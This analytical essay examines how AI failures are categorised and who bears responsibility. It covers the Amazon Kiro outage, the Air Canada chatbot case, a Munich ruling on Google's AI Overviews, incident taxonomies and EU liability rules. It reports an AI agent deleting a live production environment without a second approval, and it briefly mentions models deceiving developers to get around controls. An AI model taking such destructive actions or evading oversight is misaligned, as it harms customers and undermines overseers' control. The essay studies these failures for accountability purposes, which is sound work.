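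The reports on the December disruption describe at least four contributing factors, meaning conditions without which the failure would not have happened or would have done less harm.

| Contributing factor | Who reported it | What might have happened without it |
|---|---|---|
| Kiro chose to delete and recreate the environment | The Financial Times's sources | Kiro makes a smaller change and the service stays up |
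| The engineer's permissions were too broad | Amazon | The system refuses the deletion |
| Kiro had the same permissions as the engineer | The Financial Times | Kiro has to ask someone with more authority |
| Nobody else had to approve the change | The Financial Times | A colleague may notice the problem and stop it |

The newspaper's sources stressed the agent's choice to delete, and Amazon stressed the system that allowed it. Both accounts can be right, because the deletion needed both factors. Experts often disagree about which single step made a long task fail, so listing several factors is also safer than picking one.

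Only the words "not AI" in Amazon's statement are hard to reconcile with the other account. If Kiro chose the deletion, AI contributed to the outage in the ordinary sense. Amazon may have meant only that Kiro didn't malfunction, which could be true. A headline that says an AI tool "caused" the outage is misleading in the opposite way if readers take it to mean that the tool was the only cause.

Kiro's authorization setting may be a fifth factor. Amazon says Kiro asks for authorization by default before it acts. It is unclear whether someone had switched that off or whether the engineer approved the deletion, and the engineer's share of the error depends heavily on which happened.

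"User error" is an odd phrase here because Amazon built Kiro, deployed it and employed the person using it, so the phrase doesn't place the fault outside the company as it would if the user were a customer. And if an administrator had set the engineer's permissions, the "user" who made the error may never have used Kiro. Amazon also sells Kiro to other companies, which gives it a commercial reason to prefer an explanation that doesn't blame the tool. Outsiders, however, have no way to question the newspaper's anonymous sources.

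After the disruption, Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to production systems, which serve customers. The Decoder comments that this is hard to reconcile with the claim that the problem was simply user error. That seems fair, though the change doesn't prove the problem was more than user error. A company can tighten several controls after an incident without knowing which would have prevented it, and a hurried reviewer might have approved the deletion.

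Neither "user error" nor "AI error" describes what went wrong in Kiro's work. Kiro may have mistaken a live system for a disposable one, or recognised that it was live but misjudged how long rebuilding would take. Or it may have followed a reasonable plan that failed for some other reason. To prevent a repeat, an engineer needs to know which of these happened, regardless of who was responsible.

### Would a competent engineer have done the same?

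Amazon's argument that anyone could have caused the outage resembles the *substitution test*, part of James Reason's method for judging when a person deserves blame for an accident. The reviewer imagines someone with comparable training and experience in the same situation, knowing only what the person knew at the time. If this substitute would probably have done the same, there is little point in blaming the individual, and the reviewer should look at the conditions that would lead any competent person into the error. If the substitute would probably have acted differently, the reviewer asks whether poor training or inexperience explains the difference before calling the person negligent.

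Amazon's version is weaker because it replaces the tool instead of the person and is about what could happen, while Reason's test is about what a competent substitute probably would do. Almost any failure passes the weaker test. A person with the same permissions could have deleted the environment, and a human adviser could have invented a regulation for the tenant.

Reason designed the test for people, but it also makes sense for an AI agent if the result isn't read as a moral judgment of Kiro. Suppose ten experienced AWS engineers had the same task, permissions and information. If most of them would have deleted and rebuilt the environment, Kiro's choice was ordinary, and Amazon is right to look at access controls. If most would have tried a smaller repair or asked a colleague first, the choice was unusual, and the AI is an important part of the explanation.

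The public evidence doesn't settle this. Deleting and rebuilding is a normal way to repair a test system, so much depends on whether Kiro could tell that customers were using this one. A senior AWS employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable" and said that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue without intervention. The remark suggests that at least one insider was not surprised by what happened when agents worked unattended, but it doesn't show what a human engineer would have done.

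Amazon could test this. It could build a copy of the environment as it was in December, give the task to ten engineers who had not heard about the outage, and run Kiro on it 20 times. If Kiro deleted the environment in most runs and none of the engineers did, "coincidence" would be very hard to defend. The engineers might be more careful than usual because they knew they were being watched, but a large difference would still be some evidence against coincidence.

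The substitution test can give a different result for the engineer. According to the Financial Times, AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the same permissions, and the engineers didn't need the second approval normally required for such changes. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* adds that Amazon's leadership had set a goal of 80 percent weekly use for Kiro and was tracking adoption closely. Many competent engineers would probably have let Kiro proceed under those conditions. If so, the engineer passes the test, and "user error" poorly describes a risk the company had created. If colleagues doing similar work normally checked each of Kiro's steps, the engineer would look more careless.

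A reviewer can apply the same test to managers by asking whether a competent head of operations would have let an agent change a live system without a second person's approval. AWS normally required that approval for changes made by people, so by its own standard the answer seems to be no. A reviewer who tests only the last person to touch the system will miss whether managers share responsibility.

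The test also doesn't measure how often mistakes happen. Amazon told reporters that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but this is reassuring only if Amazon counted the mistakes. Even at the same error rate, an agent can cause more outages than engineers do by making more changes. If engineers make 10,000 changes a month and one causes an outage, an agent that makes 100,000 changes at that rate would cause ten, even though each mistake would pass the substitution test.

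Someone who follows a shared bad habit can also pass Reason's test. If every engineer in a team approves the agent's requests without reading them, a substitute from that team would have done the same. The test helps decide whether to blame an individual, so passing it may be a good reason not to discipline anyone. Whether to compensate a customer who has lost money is a separate question.

In the tenant's case, the argument that "a person could have made the same mistake" is much stronger for the notice period than for the citation. A competent tenancy adviser might well misremember a notice period but would hardly ever make up a regulation to go with it.

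OpenAI first treated its 2026 Hugging Face incident as a security matter and later as misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer didn't intend). In *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, a commentary based on their report for a Princeton centre, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) instead call it a conventional failure of operational and technical safeguards. They warn that investigators who start from the model's behaviour risk building the company's defence.

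### Courts that leave the cause open

A court can decide who is liable for a model's error without finding out why the model made it. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia held the airline liable for what its chatbot had told a customer. As PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) recounts, Jake Moffatt consulted the chatbot after his grandmother's death, and it told him he could buy a full-fare ticket and claim a bereavement discount within 90 days. The airline didn't offer that discount retroactively and refused to pay. It argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements, which tribunal member Christopher Rivers called "a remarkable submission".

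The tribunal decided the case as negligent misrepresentation, which depends on whether the airline took reasonable care that its chatbot was accurate. It didn't need to know what had happened inside the software. PYMNTS calls the answer a "confabulation" and defines that as a system filling a gap in its knowledge with something plausible. But that is a claim about the cause, and the chatbot may instead have had the right policy among its documents and misread it. A reviewer could even question whether the answer was a fabrication. If the airline did offer bereavement fares and the chatbot got only the timing of the claim wrong, it made a false statement about a real policy, though the airline would have owed Moffatt the same money under either classification.

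A German court reached a similar result about Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries that appear with its search results. A search for a publisher's name together with the German word for "scam" had produced an overview that began by confirming the suspicion of a scam and then linked the publisher to unrelated companies. On 28 May 2026, Munich Regional Court I (2026) ordered Google to stop repeating most of the contested statements or face a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation.

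Google argued that it was only a search engine displaying other people's information. German courts have long held search engines liable for unlawful content on other sites only after someone points out an obvious violation. The Munich court refused to extend that protection to AI Overviews because it considered the text Google's own content. This was partly because the system had summarised the results in its own words and under its own headings, but "above all" because the overview contained statements that appeared in none of the linked pages. The article listed first as a source didn't mention the publisher.

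The court therefore did rely on a classification, but one anyone could check by reading the links. It recorded that the claims had no basis in the cited sources and didn't ask why the system had produced them. *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reports the court's finding that the system had confused the publishers with other companies. That could mean the search step returned pages about the wrong firms, or the model mixed up firms whose pages it had read.

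The judgment contains some evidence on this, but not enough to classify the error. Searches on 20 January, 26 January and 10 February 2026 all produced similar false summaries. Later overviews included a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company. This correction would suggest that the error was a slip if the same system had produced it, but Google said it had revised the text through machine learning in the meantime, so the correct answer may have come from a changed system. A reviewer would have to record the kind of failure as "undetermined", although the court could still order Google to stop showing the false summaries.

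Like the tenant's deployer, Google also argued that users know they shouldn't blindly trust AI-generated information and can check the links. The court answered with a rule from German press law, under which a publisher is liable for a front-page statement that makes sense by itself, even if a reader could find out more inside. The overview was a complete answer and contained no hint that it might be unreliable. The court added that the feature would be much less useful if users had to check every link. A deployer that offers a legal assistant so that people don't have to read the statute faces the same problem.

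The exact wording mattered to the court, even though the cause may not have. The court considered each contested statement separately, and the publishers lost on two. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* explains that one alleged a link to a debt-collection agency. The court didn't consider this damaging enough to require Google to prove it true, and the publishers hadn't proved it false. The other statement didn't appear in either overview. This gives the tenant another reason to save the exact text of the reply.

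The ruling is preliminary, and Google has announced an appeal, according to Security Management. It is also an injunction, which orders a company to stop doing something. A claim for damages would usually raise the issue of fault as well, and the kind of failure could then matter again. For example, if the developer's tests had shown that its model regularly invents regulations, the developer would struggle to argue that the tenant's loss was unforeseeable.

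How the company handled the complaint may matter too. The publishers wrote to Google on 2 February, learned that Google could not process complaints sent to that address, and resubmitted the complaint through an online form. More than three weeks after the first letter, Google asked for further information. The court did not decide whether Google had to check an overview only after receiving a complaint, because Google had received one and still failed to compare the text with its sources. The deployer in the tenant's case is in a similar position once the complaint arrives. Whatever caused the first wrong answer, the deployer can then look up the regulation, and it will have a much weaker excuse if the next tenant gets the same citation.

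Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), a law firm's analysis, describes a decision that Berlin Regional Court II issued four days after the Munich ruling. The Berlin court rejected trademark and unfair-competition claims over AI-generated search results. It held that users understand such summaries as drawn from other people's websites, and it declined to treat them as the operator's own commercial communication. The two rulings don't conflict legally because the claims were different, but the courts disagree about how an ordinary user reads an AI summary.

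Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, sees German courts converging on the Munich view, citing decisions from Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm. This seems premature because the Berlin ruling conflicts with that view. According to PPC Land, the Frankfurt court also accepted liability only in principle and dismissed the case because the overview was not false. The Hamm court has allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, which may bring more clarity. Finding out whether a model slipped or lacked the knowledge would not settle the disagreement, because the courts disagree about whose statement an overview is.

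Neither decision divides responsibility between a developer and a separate deployer, because Google both built and deployed its system and Moffatt's claim was against the airline alone. That division also matters in the tenant's case. The tenant might win against the deployer by Moffatt's argument, and the deployer could then try to recover the money from the developer. At that point the cause of the error would become important. The developer has a good defence if the "30 days" came from an outdated handbook in the deployer's document store, but a much weaker one if the model invented the regulation despite having been given the correct act.

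### How companies and the public share out blame

Few failures reach a court. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) examined what followed 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database, a public collection built mainly from news reports. The database's editors had tagged 163 reports, on 48 incidents, as official responses by a developer or deployer. Only five of these reports met the database's own definition, which requires the company to come forward and acknowledge the incident directly. In those five, the companies said they intended to learn but didn't explain what they had learned. The other reports recorded reactions from people such as victims, parents and legislators, or remarks a company made when a journalist or regulator asked.

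When asked for comment, companies often blamed a third party or the user. After *Sports Illustrated* was accused of publishing AI-generated articles under invented authors, a spokesperson for its publisher said an outside supplier had given assurances that humans wrote them. When a system for predicting sepsis made far more errors in a hospital than its developer had advertised, the developer's spokesperson said customers could tailor the model to their own practice. This resembles Amazon's argument that Kiro works and someone set it up wrongly.

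Richards and colleagues conclude that having a known responsible party doesn't make a response more likely. The same organisation was both developer and deployer in 45 percent of all incidents, but in only 33 percent of those with a tagged response. Incidents where neither the developer nor the deployer was known made up 9.4 percent of all incidents and 29 percent of those with a tagged response.

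This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the tags include reactions from people who weren't responsible for the incidents. Most of the incidents with unknown parties involved deepfakes. When fake nude images of pupils circulated at a school in New Jersey, the reactions of parents, police and legislators counted as responses, even though no company had taken responsibility for the images. The database also relies almost entirely on English-language news, so its percentages don't describe AI failures in general.

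Richards and colleagues found no response from the developer in incidents where another business had deployed a big technology company's language model. They suggest that the shift to deployment by third parties may have reduced the pressure on developers. They also compare two incidents at Microsoft. The company published a blog post after its chatbot Tay posted racist messages, but it opened a formal investigation within a month of an incident that harmed an organisation. Two cases can't establish a pattern, but a tenant can't count on the developer to volunteer an explanation.

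Psychologists use the term *self-serving attribution* for people's tendency to credit themselves for successes and blame failures on circumstances or other people. The companies' remarks and the labels in the tenant's case fit that description, but the hospital may really have configured the sepsis model badly.

The kind of failure can also change whom people blame when they have nothing to gain. Ashktorab and colleagues' participants had no mistake of their own to excuse, yet they blamed the user more often for the time-zone mix-up than for the nonexistent article. Someone who wants to shift blame onto the user could exploit this by describing an invented source as a misunderstanding.

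To measure the self-serving part, researchers would have to vary people's roles while keeping the failure the same. They could give everyone the tenant's transcript and logs, randomly assign equal numbers of participants to act as the developer's employees, the deployer's employees or the tenant, and ask each person to divide 100 points of blame among the three parties. If the "developers" gave the tenant 40 points and the "tenants" gave themselves 10, the role alone would account for the difference, since everyone had read the same record. People with real money at stake might disagree even more.

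Sympathy for particular victims also seems to affect whom people blame. Richards and colleagues cite earlier research finding that people typically blame the human operator when an automated vehicle crashes, although the operator has little control over how the system behaves. But when a Tesla on Autopilot hit a parked police car, the third reported crash of its kind, journalists asked why the company could sell an unfinished product. The driver probably had about as much control over the car as in other Autopilot crashes, but the victim was different and similar crashes had already been reported.

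### When the user is responsible

Companies blame users too readily, but some users do deserve blame. The clearest cases involve permissions. Suppose a small business buys Kiro, turns off the requests for authorization, gives the agent full control of its live systems and leaves it unattended. If Kiro then deletes the customer database, the business would seem to bear most of the responsibility, because it removed a safeguard that the developer had switched on. This holds only if the settings made clear what the business was giving up. The AWS engineer's position was different if the employer had set the permissions and encouraged use of the tool.

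Warnings can also shift responsibility. The Munich court noted that the overview gave no sign of being unreliable, which suggests that a clear warning might have helped Google. It is uncertain how much, because the court also held that speakers are generally still liable for a statement even if others had the chance to check it. A warning surely carries more weight if it is specific, comes before the user acts and gives the user something practical to do. "Answers may contain errors" hardly meets that standard. Suppose instead that the tenant's assistant had written, "I haven't been able to confirm the notice period for your state. Call the tenancy office before you pay", with the phone number underneath. If the tenant had read this and paid without calling, the deployer would have a strong case.

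In cases of misuse, the user wants the wrong output or knows that it is wrong. Suppose a landlord asks the assistant about notice periods, gets "60 days", keeps rewording the question until it writes "30 days", and sends that answer to the tenant as legal advice. The assistant still made a false statement, and the developer should want to know why rewording the question changed its answer. But the landlord chose the wrong answer after seeing the right one, and so is mainly responsible for the harm to the tenant.

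A deployer can also expect more from some users than from others. A lawyer who files the invented regulation in court without looking it up has neglected a professional duty, and relying on the assistant is a poor excuse. Tenants have no such duty and usually no legal training, and many use the assistant because they can't afford a lawyer.

The substitution test also works for users. A reasonably careful tenant who saw the same page and knew no more law than this one would probably have relied on the answer, since it was plain, cited a specific regulation and looked like what the service had promised. But if the deployer's logs showed that most tenants who received the same answer opened the official register before doing anything else, this tenant would look unusually careless.

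Even then, the tenant's carelessness would affect only how the parties divide the loss, which many legal systems let them share. If the deployer records the complaint only as "user error", its engineers will have no reason to look for the source of the citation, and the assistant may well give it to other tenants.

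## A categorisation scheme that supports accountability

Accountability means that whoever could have prevented a failure must explain it and that the people affected can question the explanation. A categorisation scheme can't enforce these requirements, but it can make them easier or harder to evade.

### What accountability asks of a scheme

Outsiders need to be able to check the entries. The tenant can search the register but can't see what the model learned, so a claim about the model's knowledge should come with a test that someone else can inspect or repeat.

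Reviewers must also be able to apply the scheme before anyone has settled who was at fault. A court case can take years, and by then the developer may have withdrawn the model. Fault also depends on laws and contracts that differ from place to place, but those differences don't change the fact that the regulation is missing from the register.

The scheme should show who could have prevented the failure. Recording who had control does not assign blame, so the scheme can still follow the AI Incident Database's *RAIC AIID Taxonomy Policy* (2025), which asks for categories that describe incidents "without blaming implicated parties". For example, "The deployer chose the documents" remains true even if a court later decides that the choice was reasonable.

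Finally, no party should gain by choosing the label. This is the hardest demand to meet, because any label with consequences gives someone a reason to avoid it. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) describes a California law, SB 53, that requires developers of the most advanced models to report certain cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls, even if nobody was hurt. A developer that classifies such a case as a hallucination may have nothing to report. Better wording won't remove that incentive, but it helps to split the classification into several entries, have someone without a stake fill them in, and let no single entry determine a party's obligations.

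### What existing schemes record

The AI Incident Database hosts several schemes for classifying the reports it collects, but it doesn't decide whose account is right. The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) tells editors to treat an AI system as "implicated" if the harm probably wouldn't have happened in much the same way without it. It warns that the word doesn't mean the system was solely responsible or that its developer broke the law. A chatbot's wrong answer usually doesn't count as an incident if nobody relied on it. The tenant relied on the answer and lost money, so the case could qualify, but only if someone published an account of it.

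Three of the hosted schemes are relevant here. Pittaras and McGregor introduced the Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy (GMF), which covers technical causes, in *A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents*. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University (CSET) developed a taxonomy of harms. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) designed the causal taxonomy of the MIT AI Risk Repository, presented in *The AI Risk Repository*, for risks in general. By contrast, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) classify trends in harm instead of single failures in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*.

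| Scheme | What it records | Likely entry for the tenant's case |
|---|---|---|
| GMF | The system's goal, its technology and the technical causes of the failure | Chatbot; language model; "misinformation generation hazard" |
| CSET | Who or what was harmed, how, and in what circumstances | Financial loss, a tangible harm |
| MIT causal taxonomy | Entity (AI, human or other), intent and timing | AI, unintentional, after deployment |
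| Pragmatic framework | Whether a defined harm is growing faster than people's exposure to it | None; the case adds one to a count |

None of these entries would help the tenant and the developer settle their argument. The GMF label fits the wrong number and the invented regulation equally well, and the CSET entry would be the same if the assistant had misread a real act.

Because GMF covers only technical causes, it also leaves out people who could have prevented the harm. In Pittaras and McGregor's main example, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook translated his Arabic "good morning" as "attack them". Their labels for the cause include biased and limited training data. These may be correct, but the taxonomy has no category for the decision to arrest someone because of a machine translation.

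The MIT taxonomy classifies problems by who or what caused them, but its "human" category covers both a developer who chooses poor training data and a user who misuses the product. Resolving a dispute between them requires telling the two apart. The alternative category, "AI", doesn't identify anyone who could explain the failure or pay for it. On the AI Incident Database's *MIT* page, 699 of 988 incidents have that label.

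Mengesha and colleagues start with a question that specifies who is at risk, what exposes them, which harm to count and over what period. For the tenant's assistant, the question might be how many of its answers to tenants cite a nonexistent regulation each month. An analyst then estimates harms and exposure separately. If use is growing but harm per use is not, the trend is "mitigating". If harm per use is rising and use isn't falling, it is "escalating". The trend would help a regulator decide where to look, but it would not show what went wrong in any one reply.

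### How these schemes handle doubt

GMF handles evidence best. Annotators mark each label as "known" or "potential", attach the passages that support it and can explain their reasoning. In the first 41 incidents, slightly more than half of the labels were only "potential". The AI Incident Database's *GMF* page defines a "known" cause as one that almost certainly contributed. But "known" reflects an annotator's confidence, usually after reading news reports, and doesn't mean that anyone inspected the system.

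Pittaras and McGregor treat disagreement between annotators as a sign that a failure is hard to diagnose, which seems sensible, but they published no agreement figure. They also planned to show new annotators the labels others had already assigned, which would help beginners learn the scheme but make any later agreement less informative.

CSET had two people classify each incident independently, then used peer review and random checks, according to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts*. It also defined its terms carefully. For example, CSET's *Adding structure to AI harm* (2023) requires tangible harm to be "observable, verifiable, and definitive". *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reports that such definitions and worked examples reduced disagreement between annotators but didn't eliminate it. It gives no figure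 for the reduction. CSET stopped this work in 2024 after classifying nearly 300 incidents.

A language model assigns the database's MIT labels automatically. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a small test of this approach, in which two experts independently classified ten incidents and then agreed on joint labels. On the severity of harm, the experts' agreement with each other was only 0.31 on weighted kappa, which counts near misses as partial agreement. On the causal taxonomy, all eight models tested matched the joint labels more often than the experts had matched each other.

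This is weaker support for automatic labelling than it seems. A joint label, like a majority label, is easier to match than one person's. The test also counted exact matches on the causal taxonomy without correcting for chance. In the database, 97 percent of incidents are labelled "post-deployment" for timing, so two reviewers who labelled timing at random in the same proportions would agree about 94 percent of the time.

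Mengesha and colleagues grade the evidence for their estimates in four tiers, from direct measurement to abstention. They treat abstention as a valid finding, and an analyst abstains if the plausible range spans more than two orders of magnitude. They also calculate how uncertainty in the estimates affects the final category. These steps show a reader how firm a trend is, but not whether two analysts would have asked the same question or counted the same reports.

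When news articles disagree about an event, the OECD's incident monitor goes with the majority. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, if two of three articles describe a hazard and one describes an incident, the monitor classifies the event as a hazard. This method is quick and consistent, but news outlets copy each other, so two rewrites of a company's press release could outweigh one careful investigation.

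### A record with separate fields

The record proposed here is a new synthesis. It combines the re-elicitation test and the distinction between defects and causes with GMF's practice of attaching evidence to each label. No database or regulator uses it in this form, and nobody has measured its reliability. It has six fields:

- *Observable defect.* What is wrong with each claim or action, and by which standard, with no cause given. Sidhu and colleagues' template for incident reports similarly tells reporters to describe what the system did and "avoid causal explanations".
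- *Knowledge test.* The result with its count, the model version and the settings, or the reason nobody could run the test.
- *Doubt.* Whether the reply expressed uncertainty about this particular claim.
- *Contributing factors and control.* Each condition that made the failure possible or worse, and the party that could have changed it beforehand. Parties can share control.
- *Evidence and confidence.* What each entry rests on, who supplied it, and whether confidence is high, medium or low.
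- *Dissent.* Which party disagrees with an entry, and why, in its own words.

An independent reviewer fills in the first five fields. The parties supply evidence and write their own dissents. The scheme deliberately has no field for an overall label or for blame. The reviewer should also record the harm, but should do so last, as in the blinded review. CSET's categories would be adequate for that entry.

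Completing the record for the tenant requires some invented facts. Suppose the deployer's logs show that the assistant had retrieved an outdated handbook giving 30 days, and that the deployer's system prompt included the instruction "always cite a regulation". Suppose also that the developer still has the same model version and has run an agreed test with ten wordings of each question.

| Field | "30 days" | The cited regulation |
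|---|---|---|
| Observable defect | False in law, but matches the retrieved handbook | Fabrication: not in the register or in any retrieved document |
| Knowledge test | Slip: the model alone gives 60 days in 3 of 10 tries, but in 0 of 10 with the handbook | Slip: the model alone names the real act in 8 of 10 tries |
| Doubt | None | None |
| Evidence | Statute, logs, test results | Register, logs, test results |
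| Confidence | High for the defect, medium for the test | High for both |
| Dissent | Developer: the three right answers were luck | None |

The contributing factors need a table of their own, because some of them affected both errors. The reruns in it used the whole product.

| Contributing factor | Who controlled it | Evidence that it mattered | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated handbook in the document store | Deployer | With a current handbook, 20 of 20 reruns give 60 days | High |
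| Instruction to "always cite a regulation" | Deployer | Without it, invented citations fall from 14 to 1 in 20 reruns | High |
| The model's tendency to invent a source when told to cite one | Developer | In 6 of the 20 reruns with the instruction, it invented nothing, so invention was avoidable | Medium |
| No check of citations against the register | Deployer | The regulation is not in the register, so a check would have caught it | High |
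| Payment without looking up the regulation | Tenant | Nobody can rerun the tenant's decision | Low |

### What the record settles for the tenant

The argument about which of the three labels is right largely disappears. The tenant was right that the assistant fabricated the regulation, but it did not fabricate the number, because it had a basis for "30 days" in the handbook. The developer can no longer simply assert that the model never learned the rule. The deployer's point that the tenant should have checked remains, but as one of five factors, and the deployer controlled three of the other four.

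The table shows which party to question about each factor, but the number of factors a party controlled doesn't measure its responsibility. A party that controlled three minor factors may have done less to cause a loss than a party that controlled one decisive factor, and a reviewer could change the count by splitting one factor into two.

The developer's objection about luck is reasonable, but the comparison with a state that requires 30 days can test it. Suppose the model never answered "60 days" for that state in ten tries. If the model was equally likely to say "60 days" about either state, all three of those answers would still fall on the tenant's state about one time in ten. With 30 wordings for each state and the same proportions, 9 against 0, the chance would drop to about one in a thousand. A little more testing could therefore settle this disagreement.

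Other disagreements would remain. The developer may argue that the deployer's instruction pushed the model into inventing a source, and the deployer may reply that a model should refuse to invent sources whatever its instructions. Both accept the rerun results but disagree about what a customer can expect of a model. The record also doesn't settle what a more careful tenant would have done or who pays, though the tenant could now ask for the money with much better evidence.

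### When evidence is missing

The worked entry assumes unusually complete logs. Paeth and colleagues point out that developers and deployers may lack important facts, for example because nobody logged enough or someone destroyed the records. Even mandatory reporting would leave gaps. A scheme therefore needs rules for handling these gaps, or each party will fill them in its own favor.

- Record why an entry is missing. "Nobody ran the test", "the log never existed", "the developer deleted it" and "the developer refused to supply it" call for different responses.
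- Enter "undetermined" if nobody can run the knowledge test. Missing evidence doesn't point to a particular cause.
- Don't enter a party's claim as a finding if that party holds the evidence and won't release it. The claim goes in the dissent field, marked as unsupported.
- Note when any deletion took place and when the complaint arrived. A log that expired under a standing 30-day policy before the complaint is different from one that the company deleted afterwards.
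- Date every entry and keep the earlier versions. Sidhu and colleagues' template allows for initial, follow-up and final reports, and has reporters mark dates as known, estimated or unknown.

These rules are meant to keep the record accurate, and they don't punish a company for withholding evidence. The law has to attach consequences to an "undetermined" classification, because otherwise a developer with damaging logs would benefit from withholding them.

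### Disclosure and presumptions in EU product liability

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces the 1985 product liability rules and does supply such consequences. It makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products regardless of fault, and it covers software, including AI, as Inside Privacy explains. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* notes that a correction changed the original date, though many summaries still give it as "after 9 December". Each member state has to write the rules into its own law.

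A claimant still has to prove a defect, damage, and a causal link between them. That is difficult when the manufacturer holds the evidence. Chambers' *Defective by Design* describes how a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence if the claimant presents enough facts to make the claim plausible. Under Article 10 of the directive, a court presumes that the product was defective if the manufacturer fails to comply.

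If a product's technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the claimant may only have to show that a defect, a causal link or both are likely, and the court then presumes them. A court also presumes the causal link if the product is defective and the damage is of a kind that such a defect typically causes. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

Suppose the assistant had given the tenant dangerous instructions for relighting a gas boiler, and the tenant had been burned. The transcript and the medical records would probably make a claim plausible. The developer would then have to produce its logs and test results or face a presumption that the product was defective. The tenant would not have to prove whether the model had slipped or lacked the knowledge. A court might still have to decide whether the instructions were part of the software or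 mere information, which the directive doesn't treat as a product.

The directive would not cover the overpaid rent, though, because it applies to death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage and data loss, but not to purely financial loss. The tenant would have to rely on contract, consumer or negligence law, as Air Canada's customer did.

A reviewer shouldn't record a legal presumption as a finding. If a court presumes a defect because the developer withheld its logs, the correct entry is "undetermined; court presumed a defect". An engineer who read only "defective" might look for a fault in the model when nobody has established that there is one.

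The record can help a court establish when a product changed. According to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a substantial modification or update may bring an older product under the new rules. A deployer whose assistant has been on sale since 2025 may therefore need to show exactly what changed and when.

### Reporting serious incidents in the EU

The EU's AI Act also requires companies to report some failures even if no one sues. Article 73 covers serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems, but not near misses. Serious incidents include a death, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and serious harm to property. Sidhu and colleagues give the deadlines as two days for critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death and 15 days for other cases.

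These duties will have little practical effect for some time. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment to the Act postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. Even then, an overpaid month's rent is very unlikely to qualify as serious harm to property.

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act treats as posing systemic risk, have separate duties that the amendment did not postpone in this way. They report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. The code of practice they can sign to show compliance calls for a root-cause analysis that describes the outputs that led to the incident and the factors that contributed to them, including the inputs and any safeguards that failed or were circumvented. Despite its name, this analysis is close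 to a list of contributing factors.

The Commission's reporting template for these models has companies describe what went wrong and the likely cause in the first report, then give the definitive root causes in the final report. That seems right, because a company that must name a cause within days will often guess, and may then defend its guess. Sidhu and colleagues warn that open questions with little guidance can also produce uninformative answers. For example, a company could write "the model hallucinated" for both what went wrong and the likely cause, which would tell the regulator very little.

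The larger weakness is that outsiders can't check these reports. Mengesha and colleagues note that the reports go to different authorities, which have no duty to combine or publish them. A tenant would not learn that the same model had invented regulations elsewhere. Regulators could reduce this problem by publishing the observable defect and the level of confidence in each finding, while withholding trade secrets and personal data.

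### Cost, gaming and simple statistics

Companies may receive too many complaints to fill in a six-field record for each one. GMF's annotators took 20 to 30 minutes per incident while they were still inventing labels, and three to five minutes once suitable labels existed. At those rates, 1,000 complaints would take between 50 and 500 hours. But the annotators were only reading published reports. Retrieving logs, running tests and hearing from both sides would take much longer.

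Most complaints don't need a full record, just as most don't need blinded review. The full record is worth the effort if someone has suffered a real loss, if the parties disagree, or if the same defect keeps coming back.

Companies could also game the fields. A developer could train its model to add "I may be wrong" to every sentence, so that the doubt field is always marked "yes". A reviewer can detect this by checking whether the model hedges just as often when it is right. A deployer could list ten trivial things that the user might have done differently. To prevent this, each factor needs evidence that changing it would have made a difference, and the reviewer decides who controlled it.

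Separate fields don't give shares that add up to 100 percent, as a single label per failure does, so managers and regulators may miss having one simple number. But that number can mislead. When Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for chatbots that encouraged or failed to discourage self-harm, they found two matching records for 2024 and 12 for 2025. The 12 records represented an estimated 10,000 to 110,000 harms, because some of them described a pattern across many conversations.

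Simple counts also depend on who reports incidents. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) found that four named people had submitted about half of the incidents in the database.

The observable-defect field can still produce useful rates. Suppose the deployer finds 40 invented regulations among 10,000 answers in January and 60 among 30,000 in June. The count rises by half, but the rate falls from 0.4 to 0.2 percent. Anyone with access to the register could check the figures by sampling the answers.

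### Candour and confidential reporting

A company that writes down "our document store was outdated" creates evidence against itself, so its lawyers may well advise it to write less. Agarwal and Nene found that the two public databases they examined offered no incentive to report, and they suggest that fears about data privacy also discourage people from reporting. If companies investigate less because they have to keep a more detailed record, everyone could end up knowing less than before.

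Aviation has a partial solution. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential safety reports from pilots, air traffic controllers and others for the US aviation regulator. It removes identifying details before sharing the reports. The regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. This protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes, and the regulator can still act on evidence it obtains from other sources.

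These limits are important for AI. After a plane crash, investigators can largely do without the pilot's confidential report because they still have the flight recorders, radar data and wreckage, but in the tenant's case the developer and deployer hold nearly all the evidence. If confidentiality covered their logs, it would protect them from the tenant they had harmed.

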